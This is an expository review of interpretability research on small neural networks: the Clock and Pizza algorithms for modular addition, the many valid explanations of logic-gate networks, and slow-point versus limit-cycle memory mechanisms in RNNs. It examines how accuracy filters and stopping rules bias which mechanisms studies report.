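Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the Clock and investigated whether similar networks always learn it. They used a modulus of 59 and began with two one-layer transformers. One had ordinary attention, which uses the inputs themselves to set how much each one contributes. This lets the network multiply, which the Clock requires. The other had constant attention, so it simply added its representations of the two numbers. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but only the one with ordinary attention behaved like a Clock. Zhong and colleagues called the other network's algorithm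 the Pizza.

| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Place a and b on a circle | Place a and b on a circle |
| 2 | Add their angles | Find the midpoint between the two points and double its angle |
| 3 | Score each answer by how close its angle is to the result | Do the same, but with lower scores when the midpoint is near the centre |

The resulting logits are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos(w(a+b-c)),\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

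On an ordinary clock face, each hour covers 30°. To add 10 and 3, the Clock algorithm adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1.

The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint. The sum 6 + 7 also equals 1 modulo 12, and its points are at 180° and 210°, so their midpoint is at 195°, near the edge of the circle. For 10 + 3, the midpoint is at 15°, close to the centre. These two midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre, on a line that also contains the midpoint of every other pair that adds to 1. Doubling either angle gives the direction of 30°. The area around each line forms two opposite slices, which give the algorithm its name.

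| Sum modulo 12 | Clock: correct answer | Clock: nearest wrong answer | Pizza: correct answer | Pizza: nearest wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 4 + 10 = 2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

A network can double the angle without multiplying. Its neurons use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and two such neurons can produce an absolute value. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, a few absolute values give an approximate result. In the simplest version that Zhong and colleagues describe, 6 + 7 gives about 27° instead of 30°, which is still closest to 1 o'clock.

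The last row of the table shows the Pizza algorithm's weakness. The numbers 4 and 10 are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre, and every answer scores zero. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. The constant-attention network compensated for this by using several circles. Its accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91.4% when they kept the three most prominent. The network had three more circles, on which nearly opposite pairs from the main circles were close together. With all six, it was always right. The Clock network needed only three circles for perfect accuracy.

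### Two measures that distinguish the algorithms

To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logit for an answer responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a and b inside the network:

$$s_g=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S}\text{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

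Here S is a random set of 100 combinations of inputs and answers, E is an embedding, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction. A Pizza network uses only the sum of the embeddings, so a small change to either embedding has the same effect. In a Clock network, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. The constant-attention network scored 99.37%, and the one with ordinary attention scored 33.36%.

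Distance irrelevance is the average standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its standard deviation among all pairs. In a Pizza network, the difference largely determines this logit, so the ratio is low. An ideal Clock would give every correct answer the same logit, making the ratio undefined, but in real Clocks the logits vary for other reasons and the ratio is high. The ratio was 0.17 for the example Pizza network and 0.85 for the example Clock. Zhong and colleagues give a typical range of 0 to 0.4 for Pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for Clocks.

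They then trained many transformers with an attention rate between 0 (constant attention) and 1 (ordinary attention). Among one-layer networks with circular embeddings, Pizzas dominated at low attention rates and Clocks at high ones, with the changeover at a higher rate in wider networks. Even at a rate of 1, they found a Pizza in a very wide network "after several tries", so ordinary attention does not rule out the Pizza. Without the number of tries, though, it is hard to tell how common such networks are.

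### How the runs were selected

Each run in the main experiments lasted 20,000 epochs. Zhong and colleagues then removed every run with less than 100% accuracy on the validation set, the 20% of pairs (about 696) kept out of training. A single mistake therefore excluded a run. They report that most runs reached 100%, but not how many.

They also required circular embeddings for the main plots. They took the first four principal components of the embeddings, the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and calculated how much of each component's variation follows a single wave at the best-fitting frequency. Circularity is the average of these four shares, and the cutoff was 99.5%. This is strict, because even if three components follow perfect waves, the fourth must reach 98%. The networks below the cutoff may therefore range from those with slightly distorted circles to those with no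 circles at all.

| Layers | Share of networks that count as circular |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

It is unclear whether these percentages are shares of all runs or only of the accurate ones. Zhong and colleagues describe them as shares of all the trained transformers, but they had removed the inaccurate runs, and the one-layer percentage accompanies a plot that contains only runs with 100% accuracy. Suppose that 90% of one-layer runs passed the accuracy filter. If 34.31% is the share of successful runs that were circular, the main plots show about 31% of all runs. If it is the share of all runs, and every circular run passed, then about 38% of successful runs were circular. Under both readings, non-circular networks were the majority of successful one-layer runs as long as more than about 69% of runs passed. In the deeper networks, they were a large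 majority even if only half of the runs passed.

The percentages also depend on the settings that Zhong and colleagues sampled. The percentages combine networks with attention rates from 0 to 1 and, for one-layer networks, different widths, so they don't show how often the ordinary transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied would be non-circular.

### Separating the two filters

The circularity requirement, which tested a network's internal form rather than whether it could add, probably excluded more networks than the accuracy filter. If 90% of 1,000 one-layer runs passed the accuracy filter, it would remove 100. If 34.31% of the remaining 900 were circular, the circularity requirement would then remove about 591.

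In Zhong and colleagues' filtered plots, most networks have either low gradient symmetricity, like a Clock, or low distance irrelevance, like a Pizza. They acknowledge that the unfiltered plots are noisier. Their claim that these two algorithms dominate is explicitly about circular networks.

The circularity filter does not seem to produce the changeover between the two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues gave the two input numbers separate embeddings in one variation and added an equals sign to the input in another. Circularity was no longer well defined in these cases, so they plotted every run with 100% accuracy. Clocks, Pizzas and the changeover still appeared.

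The accuracy filter can't be checked in a similar way, because the paper gives no results for the runs that made mistakes. The filter may have excluded one type of network more often than the other. A Pizza network that developed too few extra circles could get a few nearly opposite pairs wrong, and a single error on a validation pair would exclude it. If this happened often, Pizza networks would be underrepresented among those that remained. But Clock networks may also have failed for other reasons, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

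### What is known about the non-circular networks

Zhong and colleagues show two examples of non-circular networks, one with embeddings that vary along something like a straight line and one with embeddings that trace a complicated curve in three dimensions. Non-circular networks were more common among deeper transformers, and they also appeared at low attention rates. Zhong and colleagues did not analyze how these networks perform addition, leaving that for future work.

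The two measures were designed to tell a Clock from a Pizza, so they cannot identify these mechanisms. Zhong and colleagues also trained a simpler network that concatenated the two embeddings instead of adding them. It was usually non-circular and had very high distance irrelevance. By that measure alone it would look like a Clock, but the logit pattern of a circular example they examined differed slightly from a Clock's.

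A network that looks irregular may also have a simple mechanism that the researcher's tools do not reveal. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes such a case in networks that multiply modulo 113. The networks seem to use a dense mixture of frequencies when analyzed with waves suited to addition, but a few frequencies are enough when the waves suit multiplication. The algorithm converts multiplication into addition. Some non-circular addition networks might likewise be easier to understand with a different analysis, though nobody has yet shown this for the networks that the circularity filter removed.

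### Pizza patterns early in training

Zhong and colleagues tracked one network with ordinary attention during training and saw an early Pizza-like pattern in its logits, which gradually disappeared as the network became a Clock. If they had stopped training as soon as accuracy reached a lower threshold, the network might still have resembled a Pizza.

Lowering the accuracy threshold applied after 20,000 epochs would instead add networks that still made mistakes at the end of training. Some of them might be stuck at a Pizza-like stage, but the early training of one successful network is weak evidence for that.

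A network with constant attention was 99.7% accurate after 600 epochs, and removing an extra circle of the kind that helps with nearly opposite pairs reduced this to 97.9%. In the fully trained example network, removing all the extra circles reduced accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. A rule that stopped training at 99% accuracy would therefore have selected a network that depended more on its extra circles.

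### Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a more general algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

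In their account, neurons that share a frequency respond to a set of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Each frequency arranges the numbers differently, so the sets differ. The correct answer is in all of them, so it has the highest total when the scores are added. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

In this account, networks can carry out the steps differently. McCracken and colleagues compare this to two computer programs that perform the same search but store their data differently. Whether training produces one mechanism or two then depends partly on how detailed the description is. The share of Clocks among accurate networks is meaningful at the level of detail Zhong and colleagues chose, but at this more abstract level the Clock and Pizza algorithms belong to the same category.

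McCracken and colleagues studied transformers with attention rates of 0 and 1, and simpler networks without attention, all with one to four layers. In their broadest test, they trained ten seeds for each combination of many learning rates and regularisation strengths. They replaced the neurons' activity with fitted waves and checked whether the network still got every answer right. They filtered networks by accuracy but not by circularity. One analysis kept only networks with at least 99.9999% accuracy, which excluded any network that made even one mistake, since a modulus of 59 gives just 3,481 pairs.

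They also say they have answered all the open problems about non-circular embeddings, but their evidence comes from a circular network. They plotted pairs of principal components from one network trained modulo 91. Two components with the same frequency formed a circle, while two with different frequencies formed a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues, however, define a non-circular algorithm as one whose embeddings form no circle in any plane, and this network had several circles. Their circularity score also treats each component separately, so a network whose components are clean waves passes the cutoff whatever their frequencies are. The difference in frequencies explains why some plots of a circular network look non-circular, but it doesn't explain the networks that failed the cutoff.

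The broader test may still have included some of those networks, because it had no circularity filter. McCracken and colleagues do not report how many of their networks would have failed the 99.5% cutoff. They also used different training settings and no intermediate attention rates. Their universality claim is therefore plausible but unconfirmed for the non-circular networks.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice. They trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and compared activity in the first layer of neurons after attention. Networks with constant and ordinary attention gave nearly identical results. Both example networks published by Zhong and colleagues, including the supposed Clock, had the pattern expected of a Pizza. The mathematical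 part of the argument assumes that each neuron follows a single frequency, so it applies only to networks with that structure. The two examples also still differ in distance irrelevance, 0.17 against 0.85, so part of the dispute is whether such a difference is enough to make two algorithms.

The labels are also uncertain because a network can look like a Pizza or a Clock depending on which part of it the researcher measures. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a constant-attention network, which would be expected to use the Pizza algorithm. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in its logits and the Pizza formula only 86%. They traced this to weaker waves at twice each main frequency, which raise the scores of nearly opposite pairs. Zhong and colleagues had found that the Pizza formula explained over 99% in their own constant-attention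 network, but they had isolated one circle at a time.

Yip and colleagues also filtered networks by their internal structure. They trained 151 networks long enough to get every pair right. In 100 of these, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency, except for neurons with a mostly constant signal. They called these 100 the good models and ran several further checks only on them. In 78 of the 100, the phases of the neurons closely followed the predicted relationship at every main frequency. The other 51 networks were not checked for this, so the share among all 151 is somewhere between 52% and 85%.

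Later papers do not always mention these restrictions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure "a robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition and cites Zhong and colleagues among its sources. By Zhong and colleagues' measure, only about a third of their one-layer transformers were circular, and far fewer of the deeper ones. However, their strict cutoff may exclude many near-circles, and they write that embeddings usually form a circle in their two initial architectures.

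## Logic-gate networks: changing the loss cutoff and counting the explanations

The dispute about the Clock and the Pizza arose partly because researchers could describe the same network in more than one way. Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in networks small enough to check nearly every possible explanation. They also counted the explanations at different loss cutoffs (the error level at which training stops), which directly tests whether a performance threshold affects what an interpretability study finds.

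### The networks and the two searches

Each network takes two inputs, A and B, and passes them through two hidden layers of k neurons each. It has one output for each of the n logic gates it must learn. In the basic version, k is 3 and n is 1. The main example is XOR, a gate that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. For a single gate, training usually stopped when the mean squared loss fell below 0.001.

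The circuit-first search removes some neurons and connections and runs what is left as a complete network. If what is left gets every answer right, it counts as a perfect circuit. The search then looks for interpretations of the circuit layer by layer, checking whether a boundary can divide each neuron's activity into a low range, read as 0, and a high range, read as 1, so that the neuron behaves like a logic gate. Each consistent assignment of gates to all the neurons is one interpretation.

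The algorithm-first search starts with the 56 formulas that express XOR using AND, OR and NOT within the depth that the basic network allows, ignoring differences in the order of terms. For each formula, the search looks for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps and tests them with interchange interventions. A mapping from steps to neurons is perfect if its IIA is 100%. The search counts only mappings it classes as minimal, to avoid counting nested versions of the same mapping.

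Méloux and colleagues found the following in one network that computed XOR perfectly:

| What they counted | Number | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | Parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own |
| Interpretations per circuit | 535.8 on average | Ways to assign logic gates to the neurons of one circuit |
| Interpretations of all circuits | 45,543 | The first number multiplied by the second |
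| Perfect minimal mappings | 159 | Places in the network where one of two chosen algorithms fits |

The 85 circuits are not 85 separate mechanisms, because circuits can share most of their neurons, and adding an unnecessary connection to a perfect circuit may leave all its answers correct. The 159 mappings come from only two candidate algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, so the test could not distinguish between them.

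The counts also vary widely between networks. A second XOR network of the same size had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations in total. The algorithm-first search tested all 56 formulas on this network, and four fitted, with 12 mappings in total.

### Why one network has so many explanations

Some of the interpretations exist because a neuron's activity has more than two levels. One circuit from the second XOR network had 24 interpretations. One of its neurons is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are 1. A boundary at 0.321 separates the first case from the others, which makes the neuron a NOR gate (1 only when both inputs are 0). A boundary at −0.003 separates the last case, which makes it a NAND gate (0 only when both inputs are 1). Both readings fit the activity, and each can be combined with several readings of the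 later neurons.

The algorithm-first counts include some differences that are only a matter of naming. Two of the four formulas that fitted the second network were

$$\neg(A\land B)\land(A\lor B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\neg\big((A\land B)\lor\neg(A\lor B)\big)$$

where ¬ means NOT, ∧ means AND and ∨ means OR. The first formula checks that the inputs are not both 1 and that at least one of them is 1. The second checks that neither "both are 1" nor "both are 0" is true. Both formulas fitted the same pairs of neurons. Wherever the first has a variable, the second has its negation, so they predict the same result for every swap and no interchange intervention could distinguish them.

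The other two formulas, which add a redundant check that at least one input is 1, are related to each other in the same way. If formulas that differ only by such renaming count as one, the four algorithms become two and the 12 mappings become six. The network still has no unique explanation, but the explanations disagree less than the raw count suggests.

Other features of the search make the counts too low. In the main experiments, the circuit-first search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components, because the number of larger circuits grows too quickly. It also matched each gate to a single neuron, so it missed any gate spread across several neurons.

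### Changing the loss cutoff

Networks may have so many explanations because training stops before they implement their gates exactly. Méloux and colleagues tested this by training basic networks with loss cutoffs from 0.1 down to 0.000001 and repeating both searches.

| What they counted | Effect of the cutoff |
|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | Significantly fewer at 0.1, with no significant change at lower cutoffs |
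| Interpretations per circuit | Significantly fewer at 0.1, with no significant change at lower cutoffs |
| Algorithms that fit | Modestly but significantly fewer at 0.00001 and below |
| Mappings per algorithm | No significant change |

These cutoffs are easier to interpret as accuracy. The correct output is always 0 or 1, so an answer is wrong if it is off by more than 0.5, a squared error above 0.25. With four equally common inputs, one wrong answer puts the mean squared loss above 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625. A network that stops just below a cutoff of 0.1 can therefore get one input wrong, while any cutoff below 0.0625 guarantees that all four answers are right.

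| Loss cutoff | Largest possible error on any one input | Can an answer be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | Yes, one of the four |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | No |
| 0.001 | 0.063 | No |
| 0.00001 | 0.0063 | No |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | No |

These figures are approximate when training adds random noise to the inputs. They still show that most of the experiment compared networks with perfect accuracy. A filter that required 100% accuracy would not distinguish networks with a loss of 0.01 from networks with a loss of 0.000001, although somewhat fewer algorithms fitted the lower-loss networks.

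Neither search was sensitive to the loss cutoff around the usual value of 0.001. A moderately stricter or looser cutoff would have led to much the same counts, which supports the main conclusion. The problem of multiple explanations remained even at the strictest cutoffs.

Other choices had much larger effects. As k rose from 2 to 5, the median number of circuit interpretations per network grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

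Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. The loss cutoff was proportional to the number of gates. If the loss was an average over the gates, networks with more gates did not have to learn each one as precisely. This is unlikely to explain the decline, because the number of explanations for single-gate networks hardly varied between cutoffs of 0.01 and 0.001.

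*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up study on similar networks, also found that wider hidden layers produced more equivalent circuits and that simpler tasks left more redundancy. Training methods that encourage a network to use fewer connections were only weakly associated with uniqueness.

### Why the two searches may respond differently

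Méloux and colleagues do not explain why one search changed at the loosest cutoff and the other at the strictest, but the two tests suggest a reason. At a cutoff of 0.1, some networks may still get an input wrong, and a part of such a network would have to do better than the whole to count as a perfect circuit. Even in a network that gets every input right, an output may be so close to 0.5 that removing a single connection makes it wrong. Either problem would reduce the number of perfect circuits.

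Once the outputs are well away from 0.5, further training may make little difference to this search. Moving an output from 0.95 to 0.99 does not change the rounded answer, and a neuron keeps the same possible gates as long as its activity for different inputs stays in the same order. This would explain why the circuit-first counts levelled off.

Interchange interventions may put a network into a combination of states that no real input produces, for example when a researcher copies one neuron's state from the input (1, 1) into a network that is processing (0, 0). The loss measures only the response to real inputs, so training can change how the network responds to these combinations long after its answers are correct. Some algorithms that matched the network at a loss of 0.001 could therefore stop matching by 0.00001.

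*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper on statistical errors in the field, provides some indirect support. It argues that interchange interventions distinguish between explanations better than tests that remove parts of a network, because they test its internal states in more varied ways, but it does not examine the loss cutoff. The small decline may also be due to chance, since the experiment compared four kinds of count at several cutoffs.

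A stronger test would follow the same networks from one cutoff to the next and record which algorithms stop fitting and which swaps fail. It would also need to report any runs that never reach the strictest cutoff. If those runs were left out, the networks at 0.000001 would be a selected group, and the decline could come from selection rather than longer training.

### Untrained networks and networks with no explanation

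A few networks happen to compute a logic gate with their random starting parameters. Méloux and colleagues selected such networks, in effect applying an accuracy filter to untrained networks, and found that they too had several valid explanations. The problem can therefore occur without training. The explanations may still be true, because these networks do compute the gate somehow. But a perfect score in either search is not evidence that training created the structure the explanation describes.

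Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm perfectly if the search can transform the network's internal state with an arbitrarily complex function. In their experiments, untrained language models reached an IIA of 100% on a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence, even though they couldn't do the task. As training progressed, simpler functions were enough for a perfect match. The logic-gate searches assigned steps directly to neurons, so this flexibility can't account for the many explanations they found.

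Méloux and colleagues left some trained networks out of their main figure on network size because the searches found no valid explanation for them. Leaving these networks out can raise the typical count. For example, if five networks have 0, 0, 4, 8 and 12 explanations, the median is 4, but it rises to 8 without the two zeros.

The omitted networks may also be informative. A network might use a circuit too large for the search, or spread one logical step over several neurons. As with the non-circular networks in modular addition, the lack of an explanation may have more to do with the method's limits than with the network.

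### The number of explanations is not the frequency of a mechanism

The cutoff experiment measures how many explanations fit each network. To estimate the selection bias from an accuracy filter, a researcher needs to know how often training produces each mechanism, which the experiment does not show.

Suppose two algorithms each fit all ten networks in a sample, for an average of two explanations per network. If a stricter cutoff lowers the average to 1.5, the first algorithm may now fit only five networks while the second still fits all ten, or the reverse. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to report the share of networks that each algorithm fits at each cutoff.

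Even then, the shares could add up to more than 100%, because several algorithms can fit one network. A cleaner comparison requires a property with only one value per network, such as the size of its smallest circuit. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this size in 30 recurrent networks that tracked whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s. Each network's smallest circuit was the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer, meaning that copying the set's activity from another sequence made the network give that sequence's answer more than 90% of the time.

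All 30 networks were 100% accurate, but their smallest sets contained two, three or four units. In one network, the smallest set shrank from four units to three between two saved versions, while accuracy was at or just below 100%. An accuracy filter would have kept all 30 networks despite these internal differences. However, the size of the smallest set does not identify the algorithm. The comparison also included no networks that failed the task, so it can't show how failures differ from successes.

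### Whether an explanation needs to be unique

Méloux and colleagues argue that whether several incompatible explanations are a problem depends on what the explanation is for. They are a problem if the goal is to understand how the network really works, but an engineer who wants to predict or control its behaviour may need only one that allows this, whichever it is. Méloux and colleagues also consider that a unique explanation may be unattainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

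Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one in the paper's experiments. It also seems arbitrary to reject a completely different circuit just because it has one more neuron. The paper suggests stricter tests that also account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* tried tests of this kind on a small XOR network. Several circuits got perfect scores on tests that measured only whether the circuit could restore or disrupt the correct answer. Tests of the rest of the network were more selective because they could detect influences on the answer from outside the circuit. One set of neurons scored best, but several ways of connecting those neurons tied. Stricter criteria can therefore reduce the number of explanations without leaving just one.

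*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits, because it treats uncertainty about an explanation like uncertainty about any other statistical estimate. For the second XOR network, this would mean reporting all four formulas and noting which differ only in naming. A reader could then see that every formula checks whether both inputs are 1, even though the evidence does not determine the remaining steps.

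The practical argument for accepting several explanations is strongest when they agree about what the user needs to know. Evidence from language models is mixed on whether they do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures but the same function in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which examines the consequences of submitting a circuit explanation to a regulator, found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. An explanation that predicts the model's usual answers may therefore still mislead the regulator about what would happen if a component changed.

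## Memory networks: a mechanism that changes as training continues

The logic-gate experiment compared networks stopped at different loss cutoffs, but did not follow any network past its cutoff. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) tracked one network through training and saw it switch from one mechanism to another. They also trained about 80,000 recurrent networks on short-term memory tasks (about 35,000 in the paper's first version) and counted how many failed and how many used each mechanism.

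### The task and the two mechanisms

In the main task, one of two input channels switches on for 30 milliseconds of simulated time. After a delay of up to 400 milliseconds, the network must switch on the matching output channel for 50 milliseconds. No signal marks the end of the delay, so the network must track time as well as remember the cue. In a simpler version with no cue, the network starts in a particular state and must output 0 during the delay and 1 during the response period.

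A network's state is the list of its neurons' activity levels at a given moment. Kurtkaya and colleagues found two mechanisms for timing the response. In a slow-point manifold, the state drifts during the delay through a region where it changes very slowly, and triggers the response as it leaves. In a limit cycle, the state travels around a closed loop and triggers the response when it reaches a certain part of the loop.

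A network that uses a slow point and one that uses a limit cycle can give the same answers, because training measures errors only during the trial and a full cycle takes longer than that. The two mechanisms differ if the network keeps running after the trial. With a slow point, the state settles and stays there, whereas on a limit cycle it returns to where it was earlier, and the network can respond again without a new cue.

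Kurtkaya and colleagues illustrate this with two small models, each with one trainable parameter, r. The slow-point model is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x^2+r$$

It starts at x = 0, and its output switches to 1 when x goes to infinity, at time π/(2√r). The limit-cycle model is x = sin(2πrt), and its output is 1 whenever x is negative, which first happens at time 1/(2r).

For a delay of 60 time units and a response period of 10, the right values of r are about 0.00069 for the slow-point model and 0.0083 for the limit-cycle model. In the slow-point model, x has only reached 0.026 halfway through the delay and 0.17 after 54 units, but six units later it passes any limit. The two models then produce these outputs:

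| Time | Required output | Slow-point model | Limit-cycle model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 to 70 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 to 120 | None (the trial is over) | 1 | 1 |
| 120 to 180 | None | 1 | 0 |
| 180 to 240 | None | 1 | 1 |

Any accuracy score that covers only the trial is the same for both models.

### How a stopping rule can select a mechanism

Kurtkaya and colleagues tracked a network of 100 neurons. They restricted its connections so that two numbers were enough to describe its internal dynamics, which let them map how its state moves. They trained it on the simpler task with a delay of 150 milliseconds and a learning rate of 0.01. The learning rate sets the size of each training step.

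| Training so far | Mechanism | After the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 epochs | A line of slow points | The state settles at a fixed point |
| 67,000 epochs | The line has bent into a circular pattern | In transition |
| 130,000 epochs | A limit cycle | The state keeps circling |

A researcher who stopped training at 40,000 epochs would have reported a slow-point mechanism, and one who stopped at 130,000 would have reported a limit cycle. Both would have described the network correctly at that stage. A loss cutoff can also determine which mechanism a researcher finds. If the loss is already below the cutoff during the slow-point stage, training ends there, while a stricter cutoff may extend training until the limit cycle forms.

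This kind of selection can occur even if the researcher keeps every run. Suppose 100 networks all start with slow points and later switch to limit cycles, 50 by 60,000 epochs and 90 by 100,000. If the networks pass the accuracy filter both before and after the switch, the share with limit cycles is 50% if training stops at 60,000 epochs and 90% if it stops at 100,000. Reporting the number of discarded runs would not reveal the problem, because no runs were discarded.

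However, this was a single network, and its learning rate was close to the boundary between the two mechanisms. Networks trained at lower rates may keep their slow points. The network that showed a Pizza-like pattern early on and then became a Clock is also a single case, so neither example shows how often mechanisms change during training.

### Learning rate, delay and the post-response period

At a delay of 75 milliseconds, a network trained with a learning rate of 1 failed to learn the simpler task. One trained with a rate of 0.01 learned a limit cycle, and one trained with a rate of 0.0001 learned a slow-point mechanism. Longer delays also favoured limit cycles.

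Kurtkaya and colleagues found an even larger effect when they changed the task slightly, adding a 30-millisecond post-response period in which the network had to output 0 again. This favours limit cycles, probably because a state moving around a loop leaves the response zone anyway, whereas a slow-point network that settles inside the zone keeps responding.

They compared the two versions of the task in 1,600 networks, 100 per condition, and found that limit cycles were much more common with the post-response period. They used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely such an uneven split would be if the extra period made no difference. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold when there are several comparisons. With eight, for example, it drops from the usual 0.05 to 0.00625. The differences they marked as significant had p-values below 0.01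 or 0.001.

The effect of the delay is less certain. One description of the experiment suggests that the number of training epochs varied with the delay, while another gives 500,000 epochs throughout. If networks with longer delays were trained for more epochs, the extra training could explain some of the additional limit cycles. This problem does not affect the comparison between the two versions of the task at the same delay.

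The larger experiments used the task with two cues and did not restrict the connections. Limit cycles again became more common as the delay grew. Slow-point networks disappeared when the post-response period was 50 milliseconds.

In these experiments, the learning rate also determined how long training lasted. The number of epochs was 30 divided by the learning rate, with a minimum of 1,000:

| Learning rate | Epochs | Rate × epochs |
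|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 30,000 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.316 | 1,000 | 316 |

The product in the last column is a rough measure of how far training can move the parameters. It is constant up to a learning rate of 0.03 and then rises about tenfold. Since at least one network moved from slow points to a limit cycle with more training, part of the apparent effect of high learning rates may come from this rise. The rise can't explain the effect of the delay, because the number of epochs did not depend on the delay.

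### The learning rate at which training fails

The two small models also predict when training will fail. In both, the loss has a sharp minimum at the best value of r. If r is too small, the model never responds during the trial. The loss is then flat, so its slope is zero and training stops. Too large a training step can push r from near its best value into this flat region.

The critical learning rate is the distance from the best value to the flat region, divided by the slope that drives the step. For a delay D that is much longer than the response period R, this gives

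$$\alpha_{\text{limit cycle}}\approx\frac{R}{4D^3},\qquad \alpha_{\text{slow point}}\approx\frac{\pi^4R}{4D^5}$$

Doubling the delay therefore lowers the limit by a factor of 8 for the limit cycle and 32 for the slow-point mechanism. When the delay and the response period are equal, the powers are 2 and 4 instead of 3 and 5. The two long-delay formulas give the same limit when D = π², or about 9.9 time units. At longer delays, a range of learning rates allows the model to learn a limit cycle but not a slow-point mechanism.

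In the trained networks, the highest learning rate at which they could learn the task was inversely proportional to the delay raised to the power 2.72 ± 0.07. For the slow-point networks' limit, the power was 4.05 ± 0.10. Both powers are within the predicted ranges. When Kurtkaya and colleagues removed the delay and lengthened the response period instead, the power was only 0.38, so the difficulty comes mainly from the delay.

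The exact powers depend on the analysis. In the first version by Kurtkaya and colleagues, the power was 2.40 for the overall limit and 1.57 with a post-response period. The published figures are 2.72 and 2.65. Between the versions, they added networks and changed both the rule for what counts as learning and how they estimated the longest delay networks could learn, so the effect of the new inclusion rule alone is unknown.

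### Which networks counted as having learned

Kurtkaya and colleagues scored each network in two ways. Reaction accuracy is the share of time steps in the response period when the correct output channel is the stronger one. Reaction reliability is the correct channel's average share of the total output. They counted a network as having learned the task if both scores averaged at least 0.8 over the last 10% of epochs.

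They let each successful network keep running after the trial and measured how much of the variation in its activity was slow. They classified a network as slow-point if slow variation made up at least half of the total, and as limit-cycle otherwise.

The "not learned" category combines networks that never reached 0.8 with networks that reached it but then fell below 0.6 for more than 10% of the remaining epochs. Under these rules, a network that reached 0.8 and then stayed at 0.7 fits none of the categories, and one that collapsed for a while and then recovered could count as both unstable and successful.

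The scores also cover only the response period, so a network could pass without learning to wait if it switched on the correct output as soon as the cue appeared and kept it on. The training loss does penalise early responses, but it gives more weight to errors in the response period.

Kurtkaya and colleagues plot the share of failed runs for each learning rate and delay, but give no overall total. They use the failures to find where learning breaks down and show one example of each kind, but they do not sort the failed networks by mechanism. One failed example and one limit-cycle example have the same learning rate (0.1) and delay (180 milliseconds) and differ only in their seed, so those two settings alone do not determine whether a run fails.

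### How dropping the failures would change the result

Because the plots include failed runs, readers can see whether a mechanism becomes more common or its competitor just fails more often. Dropping the failures would hide this difference. Suppose a researcher trains 100 networks at each of two delays:

| | Slow-point | Limit cycle | Failed | Limit cycles among all runs | Limit cycles among successful runs |
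|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay | 60 | 35 | 5 | 35% | 37% |
| Long delay | 5 | 35 | 60 | 35% | 88% |

At each delay, 35 out of 100 networks learned a limit cycle. The longer delay only made the slow-point mechanism harder to learn. If the researcher reports only successful runs, the share of limit cycles rises from 37% at the shorter delay to 88% at the longer one, which makes it look as if longer delays lead networks to develop limit cycles.

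High learning rates can produce the same effect. At long delays, the slow-point mechanism has the lower critical learning rate, so it fails first as the rate rises.

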